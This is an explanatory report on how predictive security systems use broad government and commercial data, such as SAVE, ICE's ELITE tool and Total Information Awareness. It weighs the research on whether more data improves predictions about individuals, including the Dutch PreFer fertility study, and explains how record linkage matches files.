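# Broad data access for predictive security systems: effects on accuracy, power and oversight

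## What are predictive security systems, and which data can they reach?

A predictive security system is software that uses past and current data to estimate which people, places or events pose a threat, so that someone can act beforehand. Governments use these systems to screen airline passengers, look for fraud in benefit claims, decide where police should patrol and detect epidemics in their first weeks. Unlike a detective, who usually starts from a crime and looks for the culprit, these systems start from people's records and predict harm that may never happen.

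The debate over predictive security systems is largely about data. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who ran a Pentagon research office in 2002, wanted to "break down stove pipes" between commercial and government databases. Elon Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), blamed fraud on government databases that "don't talk to each other". Both remarks appear in Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025), an essay critical of DOGE. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replies that agencies kept much of this information apart on purpose, partly so that one arm of government could not use another's files to punish people. Wider access might improve the predictions, but it also gives operators more power over the people in the records and may leave overseers unable to follow what the system does.

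### From records to flags

The system first takes in records. If they come from more than one place, software has to determine which belong to the same person and join them, a step known as record linkage. Then a rule or a model compares each person with a watchlist, a profile that an analyst wrote, or a statistical pattern drawn from past cases. The result is often a score, and the system flags everyone whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. A flag means only that a person or event deserves attention, and an official still decides whether to search a bag or knock on a door.

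Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, uses a tool called ELITE from the software firm Palantir. According to a January 2026 report by the news site 404 Media, which EFF quotes, ELITE takes in addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the Medicaid health insurance program, and from other sources. It maps possible deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each and attaches a "confidence score" to the person's current address. The score is an estimate of where someone lives, not of whether they are dangerous.

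The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), a federal service for checking citizenship and immigration status, is a borderline case because it does not make forecasts. A state uploads its voter roll, SAVE compares the entries with federal records, and officials get back the names of voters who may not be citizens. The government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) stresses that SAVE supplies "point in time" information and does not itself determine whether anyone is eligible for a benefit or license. But SAVE does flag people, and a lawsuit has made public an unusual amount of information about its data sources.

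Some systems forecast events rather than score people. An epidemic model, for example, uses case counts and laboratory results to predict the number of infections in a region in a given week. It can usually work with totals, without identifying who is infected. A system that scores people has to link data to individuals, so more data has different implications for the two kinds of system.

Searches also differ in where they begin. A subject-based search starts from a known suspect, whom investigators already have a reason to look at, and gathers data about that person and their contacts. ICE plans to hire about 142 contract analysts for roughly this kind of work, which ICE calls "network, link, and relationship analysis" in its documents, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter on defense and surveillance firms. Such a search can still grow quickly.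 If everyone has 100 contacts, going two steps out from one suspect takes in as many as 10,000 people.

A pattern-based search starts from a profile or model and looks through everyone's data for people who fit it. Suppose an analyst believes that bombers rent a van and buy fertilizer without owning a farm. Rental firms and garden suppliers must open the records of all their customers before the search can start, since nobody knows who will match. A pattern-based search therefore requires broad access, which is only a convenience for a subject-based search. A bulk SAVE check is pattern-based because it checks every voter on the roll against the profile "registered to vote, and not a citizen according to federal records".

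### How wide is wide?

Data access scope is how much data a system may access. It has at least six dimensions: the number of sources, the population they cover, how detailed they are, how far back they go, how easily an operator can link them, and what the operator may use them for.

The overhaul of SAVE in May 2025 expanded its access in most of these ways at once. According to *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026), the federal district court ruling on the overhaul, SAVE had previously drawn on limited records from the Departments of Homeland Security, State and Justice, and the overhaul added the Social Security Administration's master file. That file covers natural-born citizens, so the population SAVE covers grew from people with an immigration record to most Americans. The file holds names, dates and places of birth, citizenship indicators,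 death records and Social Security numbers. Because Social Security numbers also appear in tax, benefit and payroll records, they make it far easier to link more sources later.

The way SAVE is used also changed. It now accepts bulk searches, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reports that more than 60 million voter records had gone through SAVE.

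The Social Security Administration's earnings files are a better example of long history than SAVE, which reports a person's status at one moment. According to Brookings, they hold an individual earnings history for each of the more than 350 million Social Security numbers the agency has assigned. The Department of Veterans Affairs has more detailed files than either, including notes from former service members' therapy sessions.

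How a system uses data gets less attention than how many databases it can reach, and probably deserves more. When an operator sends a query, the data stay with the agency that holds them, and that agency can log or refuse the request. A bulk copy ends this control, because the recipient can then run any query without asking permission. If the operator trains a model on the data, deleting the copy does not remove what the model has learned, and the operator can apply the model to people who were never in the data.

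The sources may be scientific, governmental or private. A shared archive of virus genomes is a scientific source, and a typical entry describes a virus and gives the place and date of sampling. The Social Security master file is a governmental source. Private sources include the location histories that phone apps collect and data brokers sell. These histories may not include names, but it isn't hard to link a phone to a person if it is at the same address every night.

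### Counting hits and misses

To ask whether wider access helps, one needs a way to score the flags. Imagine a system that screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Real threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened people who are real threats, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people that the system flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats, here 80 of 575, or about 14%.

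If harmless people outnumber threats 99 to 1, a system that catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless people will be wrong about six of every seven people it flags. This happens because 5% of the harmless group is many more people than 80% of the threats. Precision, the share of flagged people who are threats, is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Engineers can improve *r* and *f*, but *b* depends on the population.

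The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1 by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.24 here. An ordinary average would give 0.47. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everybody. Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is much less useful because a system that flagged no one would judge 99% of people correctly, compared with 94.85% for the imaginary system.

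The public rarely sees all four cells of such a table. When DOGE installed a fraud check on benefit claims made by phone, the tool flagged two claims out of 110,000 as very probably fraudulent, according to Brookings. This count doesn't show whether the two claims were fraudulent or how many frauds the tool missed. Reporters from the Texas Tribune and ProPublica found at least 87 people in Texas whom SAVE had wrongly flagged as noncitizens, a figure that The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder* repeats. That figure is only a lower bound on false positives in one state. Missed threats are the hardest to count, because nobody investigates people whom the system didn't flag.

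### Total Information Awareness and its successors

In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, proposed Total Information Awareness, an ambitious program for joining records. John Poindexter, who ran it, wanted to search what he called the "transaction space", meaning the records people create in everyday life, including those of their communications, money, education, travel, medical care, housing and visits to the vet.

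Brookings describes how the search would have worked. Teams playing the part of terrorists would devise an attack and work out which transactions it required. The government would then look for that pattern of transactions across databases, including some held by private companies, which is a pure form of pattern-based search. The program also dealt with events, through a project to detect biological attacks early from medical data and from sick animals. Its planned privacy protections were software to keep irrelevant information about Americans away from analysts, audit logs, and a way of hiding names until a court ordered their release.

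None of that calmed the public. The American Civil Liberties Union called it the closest thing to a true "Big Brother" program that the US government had ever seriously contemplated. In January 2003 the Senate voted to restrict it. In May the Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. It told Congress that the tools were still in early tests and that the search for patterns in transactions used only synthetic data. Congress ended the funding in September.

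Congress acted because of the outcry over privacy. The pattern search had not had a real trial, so Congress had no evidence about whether it worked, and we can learn very little about prediction from the episode. Some of the research continued, as parts of the program moved to a group that worked with the National Security Agency. According to later press accounts, the privacy safeguards were left behind.

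Two other programs took up the idea. The Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange, or MATRIX, began in Florida and combined state records with commercial files from a company called Seisint, which also housed the system. More than a dozen states signed up, but several withdrew over privacy and security concerns, and the program closed in 2005 after its federal funding ended. DHS meanwhile developed ADVISE, a much larger data-mining system. The department reportedly scrapped it in 2007, after its inspector general found that staff had run pilot tests on real people's data without the required privacy safeguards.

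### How agencies get data now

Today an agency can get records from another agency, buy them, demand them or hire a company to help link them.

The broadest instruction to share data is *Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), dated March 20, 2025. It tells agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", including software systems. Agency heads must also authorize sharing and consolidation of records within and between agencies, and rescind or modify within 30 days any guidance that hinders this sharing. The order's stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse rather than to improve security. The phrase "consistent with law" qualifies most of the commands, and the order's definition of an agency excludes the Executive Office of the President, so the president's own staff don't have to share their records.

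The order requires federal agency heads to secure "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal funding, even where an outside company stores the data. EFF describes the order as a mandate on all 50 state governments too, but the text puts the duty on the agency heads. This difference may matter little to a state that depends on the funding.

What agencies have built under the order is less clear than the commentary suggests. The SAVE overhaul, the best-documented case of joining data, came from a separate order on elections, which Trump signed five days later. As Sooknanan recounts, DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on May 15, 2025 and launched the expanded system a week later. She held it unlawful in June 2026, and in September the Supreme Court allowed it to operate while the case continues, as CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration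 to use SAVE database* reports. A March 2026 order goes further and directs DHS to create "State Citizenship Lists" and send one to each state, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026).

EFF counts two other data transfers as part of the same consolidation campaign. The administration ordered the Internal Revenue Service to make tax information available for immigration enforcement, and ELITE receives addresses from the health department. EFF doesn't show that officials relied on the March 20 order for either transfer. If they did, data that the president wanted opened up to catch fraud have helped officials find people to deport.

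Government agencies can buy data without a court order. Companies collect it from apps and websites, usually under terms that few users read, and brokers resell it. Agencies call it "commercially available information". At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit to this. He said under oath that the bureau buys commercially available information within the law, and that this information had produced "valuable intelligence".

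The Washington Times (2026) reported this as an admission that the FBI buys location data, and as a reversal of what the previous director told Congress in 2023. A bureau spokesperson told the reporter for FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* (2026) that Patel "did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data". Taken literally, the spokesperson is right, because the public record confirms that the FBI buys data but not what the data contains. Still, Patel could simply have answered no if the bureau bought no location data. FedScoop also quotes the head of a privacy-software company, who points out that there are hundreds of brokers and no central federal ledger of what agencies buy from them. Without such a ledger, outsiders cannot work out how much data agencies buy.

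Agencies can also compel disclosure by subpoena, court order or lawsuit. Since September 2025, the Justice Department has sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for their voter rolls, and all 26 judges who reached a final ruling dismissed the case, according to Banner and Backbone. At least 18 states still handed over their rolls in response to the department's demands, and DHS ran those voters through SAVE, according to another edition of Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A judge ruled that program unlawful in October 2026, after the files had been transferred.

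A firm under contract may supply an agency with data, or only with software for combining it. Seisint supplied both to MATRIX. Palantir says it builds tools for DHS and neither controls nor retains the data in them. ICE has committed about $303 million to three Palantir orders, though it may not have paid the full amount, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, argues that such software protects privacy because it can limit what each official sees and log what each one does. He may well be right about the software, but whether an agency's use of it protects privacy depends on who sets the permissions and who reads the logs.

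### Is there a central database?

Several parts of a central US database are well documented. The order of March 20, 2025 and the agreement that linked SAVE to Social Security records are both public; Sooknanan called the result of that link a "centralized federal database". A White House spokesman confirmed to The Atlantic that DOGE was combining data from different agencies, as Brookings notes, but did not answer questions about which data it had or how it would protect them.

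The evidence for other pieces comes only from reporting. The Washington Post wrote in 2025 that DOGE wanted a single database for the whole government. A letter from a Democratic congressman made public a whistleblower's account of DOGE staff with backpacks full of laptops, each connected to a different agency. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes an "Interagency Data System" separate from SAVE, with a central store at the immigration service that includes tax, medical and biometric data and millions of Americans' Social Security numbers. If that description is accurate, this system is closer to the feared database than SAVE is.

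The evidence is weakest on whether voter files are in ELITE. Internal records from July 2026 list data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". Democracy Docket, which found the records, first reported that ICE had shared the data, then corrected itself. A source told the outlet that the data was never entered. Banner and Backbone asks why investigators would be waiting for Palantir to enter the data if Palantir has no control over it.

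These accounts fit better with a handful of joined systems, which different officials built for different purposes, than with one database covering the whole government. None of them establishes that such a database exists. EFF's own lawyers, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), take a similar view in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*. They call the process "chaotic" and describe three waves: first DOGE, then data sharing with ICE, and then the voter rolls.

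It is unclear how much protection separate databases offer. An operator who can query five systems with the same Social Security number has most of what a single database would provide. The engineers of Total Information Awareness planned to leave many of the databases where they were and search them as if they were one.

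## Does more data make predictions about individuals more accurate?

People who argue for joining databases usually assume that more data makes a system's predictions better. It often does, at least a little, but how much depends on why the predictions were wrong, because extra data removes some kinds of error but not others.

### Learning error, missing information and chance

A prediction about a person can fail because the model learned a wrong pattern from too few examples (learning error), because the records leave out something that matters (missing information), or because the outcome depended partly on luck (chance).

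For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study to find out why a model's predictions for some of their children were wrong. The model used 12,942 survey variables, collected by age nine, to predict each child's average school grade at 15 on a scale from 1 to 4. It predicted 3.15 for a boy called Charles, who reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and no survey at age nine could have recorded this.

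Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 against a predicted 3.04. While her mother was dabbling in illegal activities, an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning. The surveys could have included a question about this sort of help but didn't. Hennessey, who got 1.25 against a predicted 2.71, had said in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four options, and it put her in the same group as children whose homes were probably much calmer than hers.

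The split can be exact. Let *y* be what happens to a person (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't) and *g* the model's prediction. Let *m* be the true average outcome among everyone with the same records, and *q* the person's probability given everything that anyone could know at the time. Then, for people outside the training data:

average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*g* − *m*)² + average of (*m* − *q*)² + average of (*y* − *q*)²

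On the right, (*g* − *m*)² is learning error, (*m* − *q*)² is missing information and (*y* − *q*)² is chance.

Suppose, in an invented example, that half of a town's residents rent and half own, and a model predicts who will move within a year. Each year, 30% of renters and 10% of owners actually move. The model was trained on a small sample, so it estimates 40% for renters, though it gets owners right. Its average squared error is 0.155. Only 0.005 of this is learning error, which more training cases would remove. Suppose also that half of each group wants to move, that only these people ever move, and that the records don't show who they are. Among them, 60% of renters and 20% of owners move. Recording who wants to move would remove another 0.05 of the error. The remaining 0.10 is chance, because nobody can tell which of the people who want to move will find somewhere to go.

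Lundberg and colleagues use only two terms because they combine missing information and chance as "irreducible error", which no better algorithm can remove while the variables stay the same. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible". They argue that error that looks irreducible with one set of variables may disappear with another, and that nobody can measure how much of it is really chance without perfect data and a perfect model. They are right, but this makes oversight harder, because an agency can always claim that the next database will reduce the error, and nobody can refute the claim in advance. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, a study of how widely posts spread on Twitter, is more pessimistic and argues that even unlimited data would leave predictions well short of certainty.

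### What each kind of data can fix

Adding more people to the training data reduces only learning error. The benefit shrinks as the sample grows, because the model's estimates are already closer to the true averages.

More variables can reduce missing information, but they make learning harder. If the 12,942 survey variables were all yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost everyone's record would be unique, so the model would have to estimate each person's risk from people with similar records. More variables also give it more ways to find similarities that are unrelated to risk. An agency that adds a database without adding cases may therefore lose some of the benefit of the extra information to learning error.

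A new source also improves predictions only if it separates people who looked identical in the existing data. If the town in the example bought phone-location data to work out who sleeps in a rented building, the data might run to billions of entries and predict moving quite well by itself. But it wouldn't improve the model at all if the housing register already showed who rents. Governments hold many overlapping records of the same facts (an address appears in tax, benefit, vehicle and voter files), so the tenth database is likely to add much less than the first.

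More history can help because a longer record of each person works like extra variables and older cases give the model more examples, though people may no longer behave as they did when those cases occurred. But even a long history leaves out what happens after the prediction, such as Charles's term in the basement. Recent data may therefore be worth more than old data. Yan and Rahal similarly point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now.

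### A near-ideal test in the Netherlands

Births are a good test of what data can do because they are common, governments record them accurately, and parents seldom try to hide them. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The teams worked in 2024 but could use data only up to the end of 2020.

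One of their two sources was the Dutch registers, which covered about 6 million people in that age group, about 4 million of whom were in the training data. The registers record income, jobs, education, benefits, housing and partners, with some of the data going back to the mid-1990s, and they link each person to relatives, neighbors, colleagues and classmates. The organizers left out medical treatments and prescriptions as too sensitive. Otherwise, the data is close to what a government would have if it joined its main civil databases without error.

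The other source was a survey called LISS. The researchers knew the outcome for only 1,382 of its respondents, and used 987 of them for training and 395 for testing. But the survey had more than 30,000 variables, including people's health, values and plans for children. Before the competition, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024) described the registers as "long" data, with many people, and the survey as "wide" data, with many variables, and noted that the registers contain nothing on attitudes.

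A total of 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models for the survey data. Twelve teams then worked with the register data and submitted 11 models. The organizers compared these models with simple baselines. One used only age, gender, education, partnership status, whether the person had children, and the age of the youngest child. Another used a single variable, built from two survey questions, on whether and when people expected to have a child.

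| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: demographic baseline | 0.19 | 49% | 12% | 0.79 |
| Registers: best model | 0.59 | 55% | 64% | 0.89 |
| Survey: demographic baseline | 0.25 | 39% | 18% | 0.69 |
| Survey: intentions only | 0.64 | 76% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Survey: best model | 0.76 | 91% | 66% | 0.89 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had a child than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

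Predictions from the registers were more accurate than those from the demographic facts, but the jump in F1 from 0.19 to 0.59 exaggerates the difference. The baseline flagged only people whose estimated probability of having a child was above 50%, which was hardly anyone, while the winning team chose the threshold that gave the best F1. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, still rose from 0.79 to 0.89. However, the winning model missed 36% of the people who had a child, and 45% of the people it flagged didn't have one.

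On the survey, most of the work was done by asking people what they intended. 

Only 38% of the submitted survey models beat the intentions baseline. When Sivak and colleagues removed the questions on intentions from the best model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The same change lowered the F1 of a model that could draw on every survey variable from 2017 to 2020 from 0.71 to 0.54, so thousands of other answers could not make up for them. But part of the intentions variable's strength had little to do with plans, because one of its categories was for people who were already pregnant or had a pregnant partner.

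#### Did the small survey really win?

The F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.76 are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey group had a child, compared with 15% of the register group. A high F1 is easier to get when the outcome is more common. The rates differ because of people who left the survey early. The researchers could include those who had reported a birth before leaving, but not those who hadn't, because their outcome was unknown.

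Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two steps. They first used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey's training data, which lowered the birth rate in that data to 15% and the best model's F1 to 0.68. They then randomly removed some of the parents from the test group until its birth rate was also 15%, and F1 fell to 0.63. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 0.56 to 0.69, which includes the registers' 0.59.

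Both models also made predictions for the same people, the survey's test group. The average squared error was 0.12 for the register model and 0.09 for the survey model. This favors the survey, though its model had the advantage of training on people from the same panel. The two AUC figures are equal. It seems safest to conclude that 4 million register records predicted births no better than a survey of about a thousand people that included the right question.

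#### Where the extra people stopped helping

The best register model scored 0.59 when trained on the full register data and 0.50 when trained on only as many cases as the survey had. Beyond about 100,000 training cases, a fortieth of the register data, adding more improved the score only marginally. The survey model's score also began to level off at about 1,000 cases, but the researchers could test it with only up to 1,688.

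The register curve describes one model with about 100 hand-picked variables. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that a model using more of the registers' detail might keep improving for longer. Two teams tried to build one. The first trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on about 19 million life histories represented as sequences of events. The second turned people's records into short written biographies and fine-tuned a language model on them. Both models scored 0.57, slightly below the winning set of decision trees, and the second team said that most of its score came from a conventional model's prediction, which it had inserted into the biographies.

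Yan and Rahal, who both took part in PreFer, had written earlier that methods like these were beginning to reach high accuracy. The competition's results are evidence against that claim for births, but they are not conclusive. The language model was small, each biography was only about three pages long, and computing time on the secure system was scarce. Newer models with more computing power might do better. But the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that the records contained little information that would help predict those births.

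#### How much was chance?

To estimate the best possible score, the researchers simulated a population and gave a model each person's age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child within three years. Everyone in the simulation acted on that preference, so the remaining uncertainty was biological: how long conception takes, whether the pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails.

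The best possible F1 depends heavily on how many births follow a contraceptive failure. If the share is 1%, the limit is about 0.96 for the registers and 0.94 for the survey. If it is 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the limits are 0.88 and 0.86. The best register model scored far below even 0.88, so biological chance explains only part of its error.

The ceiling is uncertain. The simulation leaves out layoffs, breakups and other chance events, and including them would lower the ceiling. But genetic or health data might one day predict some of what is luck in the simulation. Sivak and colleagues think they underestimated the role of chance overall, which seems likely because people's plans are much less steady than in the simulation.

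#### Joining the two sources

PreFer also tested whether combined data sources predict better than separate ones, which is the central promise of data sharing. The researchers gave the survey model the register model's prediction for each person as an extra variable. To do this, they had to retrain the survey model without some earlier data that the winning team had added. The retrained model scored 0.63 before the register predictions were added and 0.68 after.

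In further experiments, a register model limited to variables that the survey also had did not help when trained on 500,000 people. Training the same model on about 4 million people raised the score to 0.65, and adding the registers' other variables raised it to 0.68. So both more people and new information seem to have contributed to the gain. The benefit from millions of extra people is hard to reconcile with a learning curve that flattens at 100,000, but the test group had only 395 people, so differences of two or three hundredths may be noise.

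A few of the joined records for 2020 may also have contained information about the births that the models were supposed to predict, because Statistics Netherlands, which runs the registers, works out which unmarried people live together partly from the children they later have. The effect was small (without the affected people, the best model's F1 was 0.58), but any test on old security files runs the same risk, because investigators add to a file after they begin to suspect someone.

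### Hundreds of other outcomes

Births might be unusually hard to predict. The evidence on other life outcomes suggests that they aren't.

The best-known earlier test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used the same American study that Charles, Lola and Hennessey belonged to. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes from about 13,000 data points on more than 4,000 families, and even the best models were not very accurate (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The best R² for school grades was 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The winning models only slightly beat a regression with four variables that an expert had chosen. The school urged caution about predictive models, especially in criminal justice.

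*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study but expanded the test from six outcomes to 484. It used information from birth to age nine to predict how the children and their families were doing when the children were 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

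Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These change slowly or follow a regular course, so earlier measurements predict later ones well. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Scales that combine several answers were also more predictable than the rest, probably because random variations in the separate answers cancel out.

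The comparison with simple models is more relevant to data access. For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a model with just one variable, chosen automatically. The full procedure, which had about 15,000 variables available, improved R² over the one-variable model by a median of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06. The gain for height was larger, at about 0.3. But when the researchers added a second variable, the child's height relative to other children at age nine, the simple model predicted interviewer-measured height as well as the full procedure did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other studies in which a single variable, or information about the neighborhood alone, predicted about as well as much more complex methods.

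A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, the rate in the challenge's training data according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring accuracy. Suppose also that a model picks out a tenth of families whose true risk is 24%, while everyone else's is 4%. Its R² would be only about 0.06, but a housing charity would find the list very useful. A police force that assumed every family on the list would be evicted would be wrong about three in four of them.

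Three features of the study by Cantrell and colleagues limit how far its results apply elsewhere. The sample of 2,121 families was small, so learning error was probably large, and a government with millions of records might do better. The models also predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas agencies often want predictions for the next few weeks or months. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the training and test families came from the same cohort, while a working system has to predict a future in which the old patterns may have changed. The results are also provisional, because the researchers have kept half of the families aside for a final check.

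The strongest evidence on the other side comes from people's essays. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays to predict their writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The writers were all born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not apply to today's pupils. The result fits the split of error well, because an essay contains information about its writer that is missing from a table of income and addresses. Adding a modest amount of text could therefore improve predictions more than adding another million rows to the table.

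### What the research on violence shows

Violence is closer to what security agencies want to predict. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies with 40 models, covering about 2.4 million people. Most studies concerned violent crime, including reoffending and violence against partners, and the rest included assaults by hospital patients. The review covered only "black box" methods, whose workings are hard for people to follow.

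The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three of the 38 studies reported external validation, meaning a test on people from a different place or period. In one of these three, the model did not generalize well. The reviewers judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Only eight reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of people with an estimated risk of 20% turn out to be violent.

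Learning error is a large part of the problem. The review's quality standard requires more than 20 violent cases per variable for models of this kind. Only six models met it, and half of the 40 had fewer than ten per variable. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then score well on similar data. Connecting a new database adds variables but no violent cases, so by the same standard, an agency that adds 100 variables would need more than 2,000 additional violent cases.

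Two of the studies dealt with extremism. Of the 2,328 people in their samples, 1,420 (61%) were positive cases. Researchers may deliberately include many positive cases to have enough to study, and they can correct the estimated risks afterward. But a model's precision in such a group reveals almost nothing about its precision among airline passengers or voters, where real threats are extremely rare. The review also gives no prediction period for these two studies, so it is unclear how far ahead, if at all, the models predicted.

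The review shows that few researchers have tested their models in a way that would let an agency rely on them. This is weak evidence both for and against the claim that violence can be predicted.

### From births to concealed plots

Prediction error can be split into the same parts for a bombing as for a birth, but the sizes of those parts will differ. A concealed plot looks harder to predict than a birth in most respects.

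The first difficulty is that there are too few examples of plots to train on. The register model in PreFer stopped improving much at about 100,000 training cases, which included some 15,000 births because 15% of people had a child. No agency is likely to have records of 15,000 comparable plots. An agency that widens its access from one million people to 100 million adds many harmless people and hardly any plotters. The extra records are of some use because they show more of ordinary life, but they provide very little new information about plots.

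Missing information is also a bigger problem when predicting attacks than when predicting births. The most valuable variable in PreFer was people's own account of their plans, and someone who is planning an attack will lie about it or keep it out of the records. Unlike would-be parents, they may also change their behavior to avoid detection once they learn which data the agency searches. Chance limits prediction too, since a plotter may lose their nerve or fall out with an accomplice.

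More data may improve predictions of events that are already under way. Most children born in the first nine months of 2021 had already been conceived when the PreFer data ended. The register model was best at predicting the earliest births, and its recall fell most steeply over the first few months. Medical records would presumably have revealed many of these pregnancies through a prescription or a midwife's bill, and one such well-chosen source might have helped more than all the networks of neighbors and colleagues. A plot in its last weeks is similar because it may already have left traces such as purchases, messages or travel. Predicting who will turn to violence within three years is more like predicting the births of 2023, because those pregnancies had not begun when the data ended.

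The Dutch and American results therefore apply best to systems that score whole populations from administrative records, long before any act. They apply less well to short-range searches for signs of preparation. They provide little evidence about subject-based searches, which aim to learn what a known suspect is doing.

Some findings would count against applying these results to concealed attacks at all. One would be that accuracy in predicting real threats was still rising steeply when the last records were added. Another would be that messages or purchase histories clearly improved predictions in a test on plots the model had never seen. The most convincing would be a trial in which a model with the new data source found more real plots than the same model without it. The agency would fix both versions in advance, both would flag the same number of people, and outsiders would count the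 plots each found. None of the studies discussed here ran such a trial for concealed attacks. It would also have a problem that PreFer did not, since nobody can be sure what a person arrested because of a flag would have done.

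## What errors arise when separate records are joined?

The Dutch study used registers that a national statistics office had already joined. An agency that gathers files from airlines, benefit offices and data brokers has to join them itself. It may attach one person's record to another, or attach the right record but misinterpret it.

### How software decides that two records match

Separate files often lack a shared, reliable identity number that would make them easy to join, and names are a poor substitute. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of linkage methods (Binette and Steorts, 2020), reports that more than two-thirds of the authors in MEDLINE, a database of medical research, share a name with at least one other author.

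The software first cleans the fields. It splits an address typed as one line into a street number, street name, city and state, and expands "St" to "Street", so that it can compare each part with the same part of another record. Next it chooses which records to compare. Comparing every record in one file of a million with every record in another would take a trillion comparisons, so the software usually compares only records that agree on something basic, such as sex and year of birth. But if a clerk typed the wrong birth year in one of a person's records, the software never compares that record with the person's other one.

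Then the software has to determine whether each pair of records belongs to the same person. The simplest rule requires every field to match. Georgia had a law that applied this kind of rule when checking voter registrations against driver and Social Security records, and a typing error or a second spelling of a name could put a registration on hold. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a less strict method, which weighs the fields that agree against those that disagree.

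For each field, let *m* be the probability of the observed result if both records belong to the same person, and *u* the probability of that result if they belong to different people. The field's weight is log(*m*/*u*), and the software adds up the weights of all the fields. With logarithms to base 10, a weight of 2 means that the result is 100 times as likely for one person as for two different people. Here is an invented pair:

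| Field | First record | Second record | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | Lopez | Lopez | 0.95 | 0.002 | +2.68 |
| First name | Ana | Anna | 0.05 | 0.001 | +1.70 |
| Date of birth | March 4, 1981 | March 4, 1981 | 0.96 | 0.00004 | +4.38 |
| ZIP code | 77002 | 78701 | 0.20 | 0.999 | −0.70 |
| Total | | | | | +8.06 |

The first names differ by one letter. This happens in 5% of true pairs in the example but only 0.1% of pairs of strangers, so it counts in favor of a match. The different ZIP codes lower the total only a little, because people move. The combined results are about 114 million times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two.

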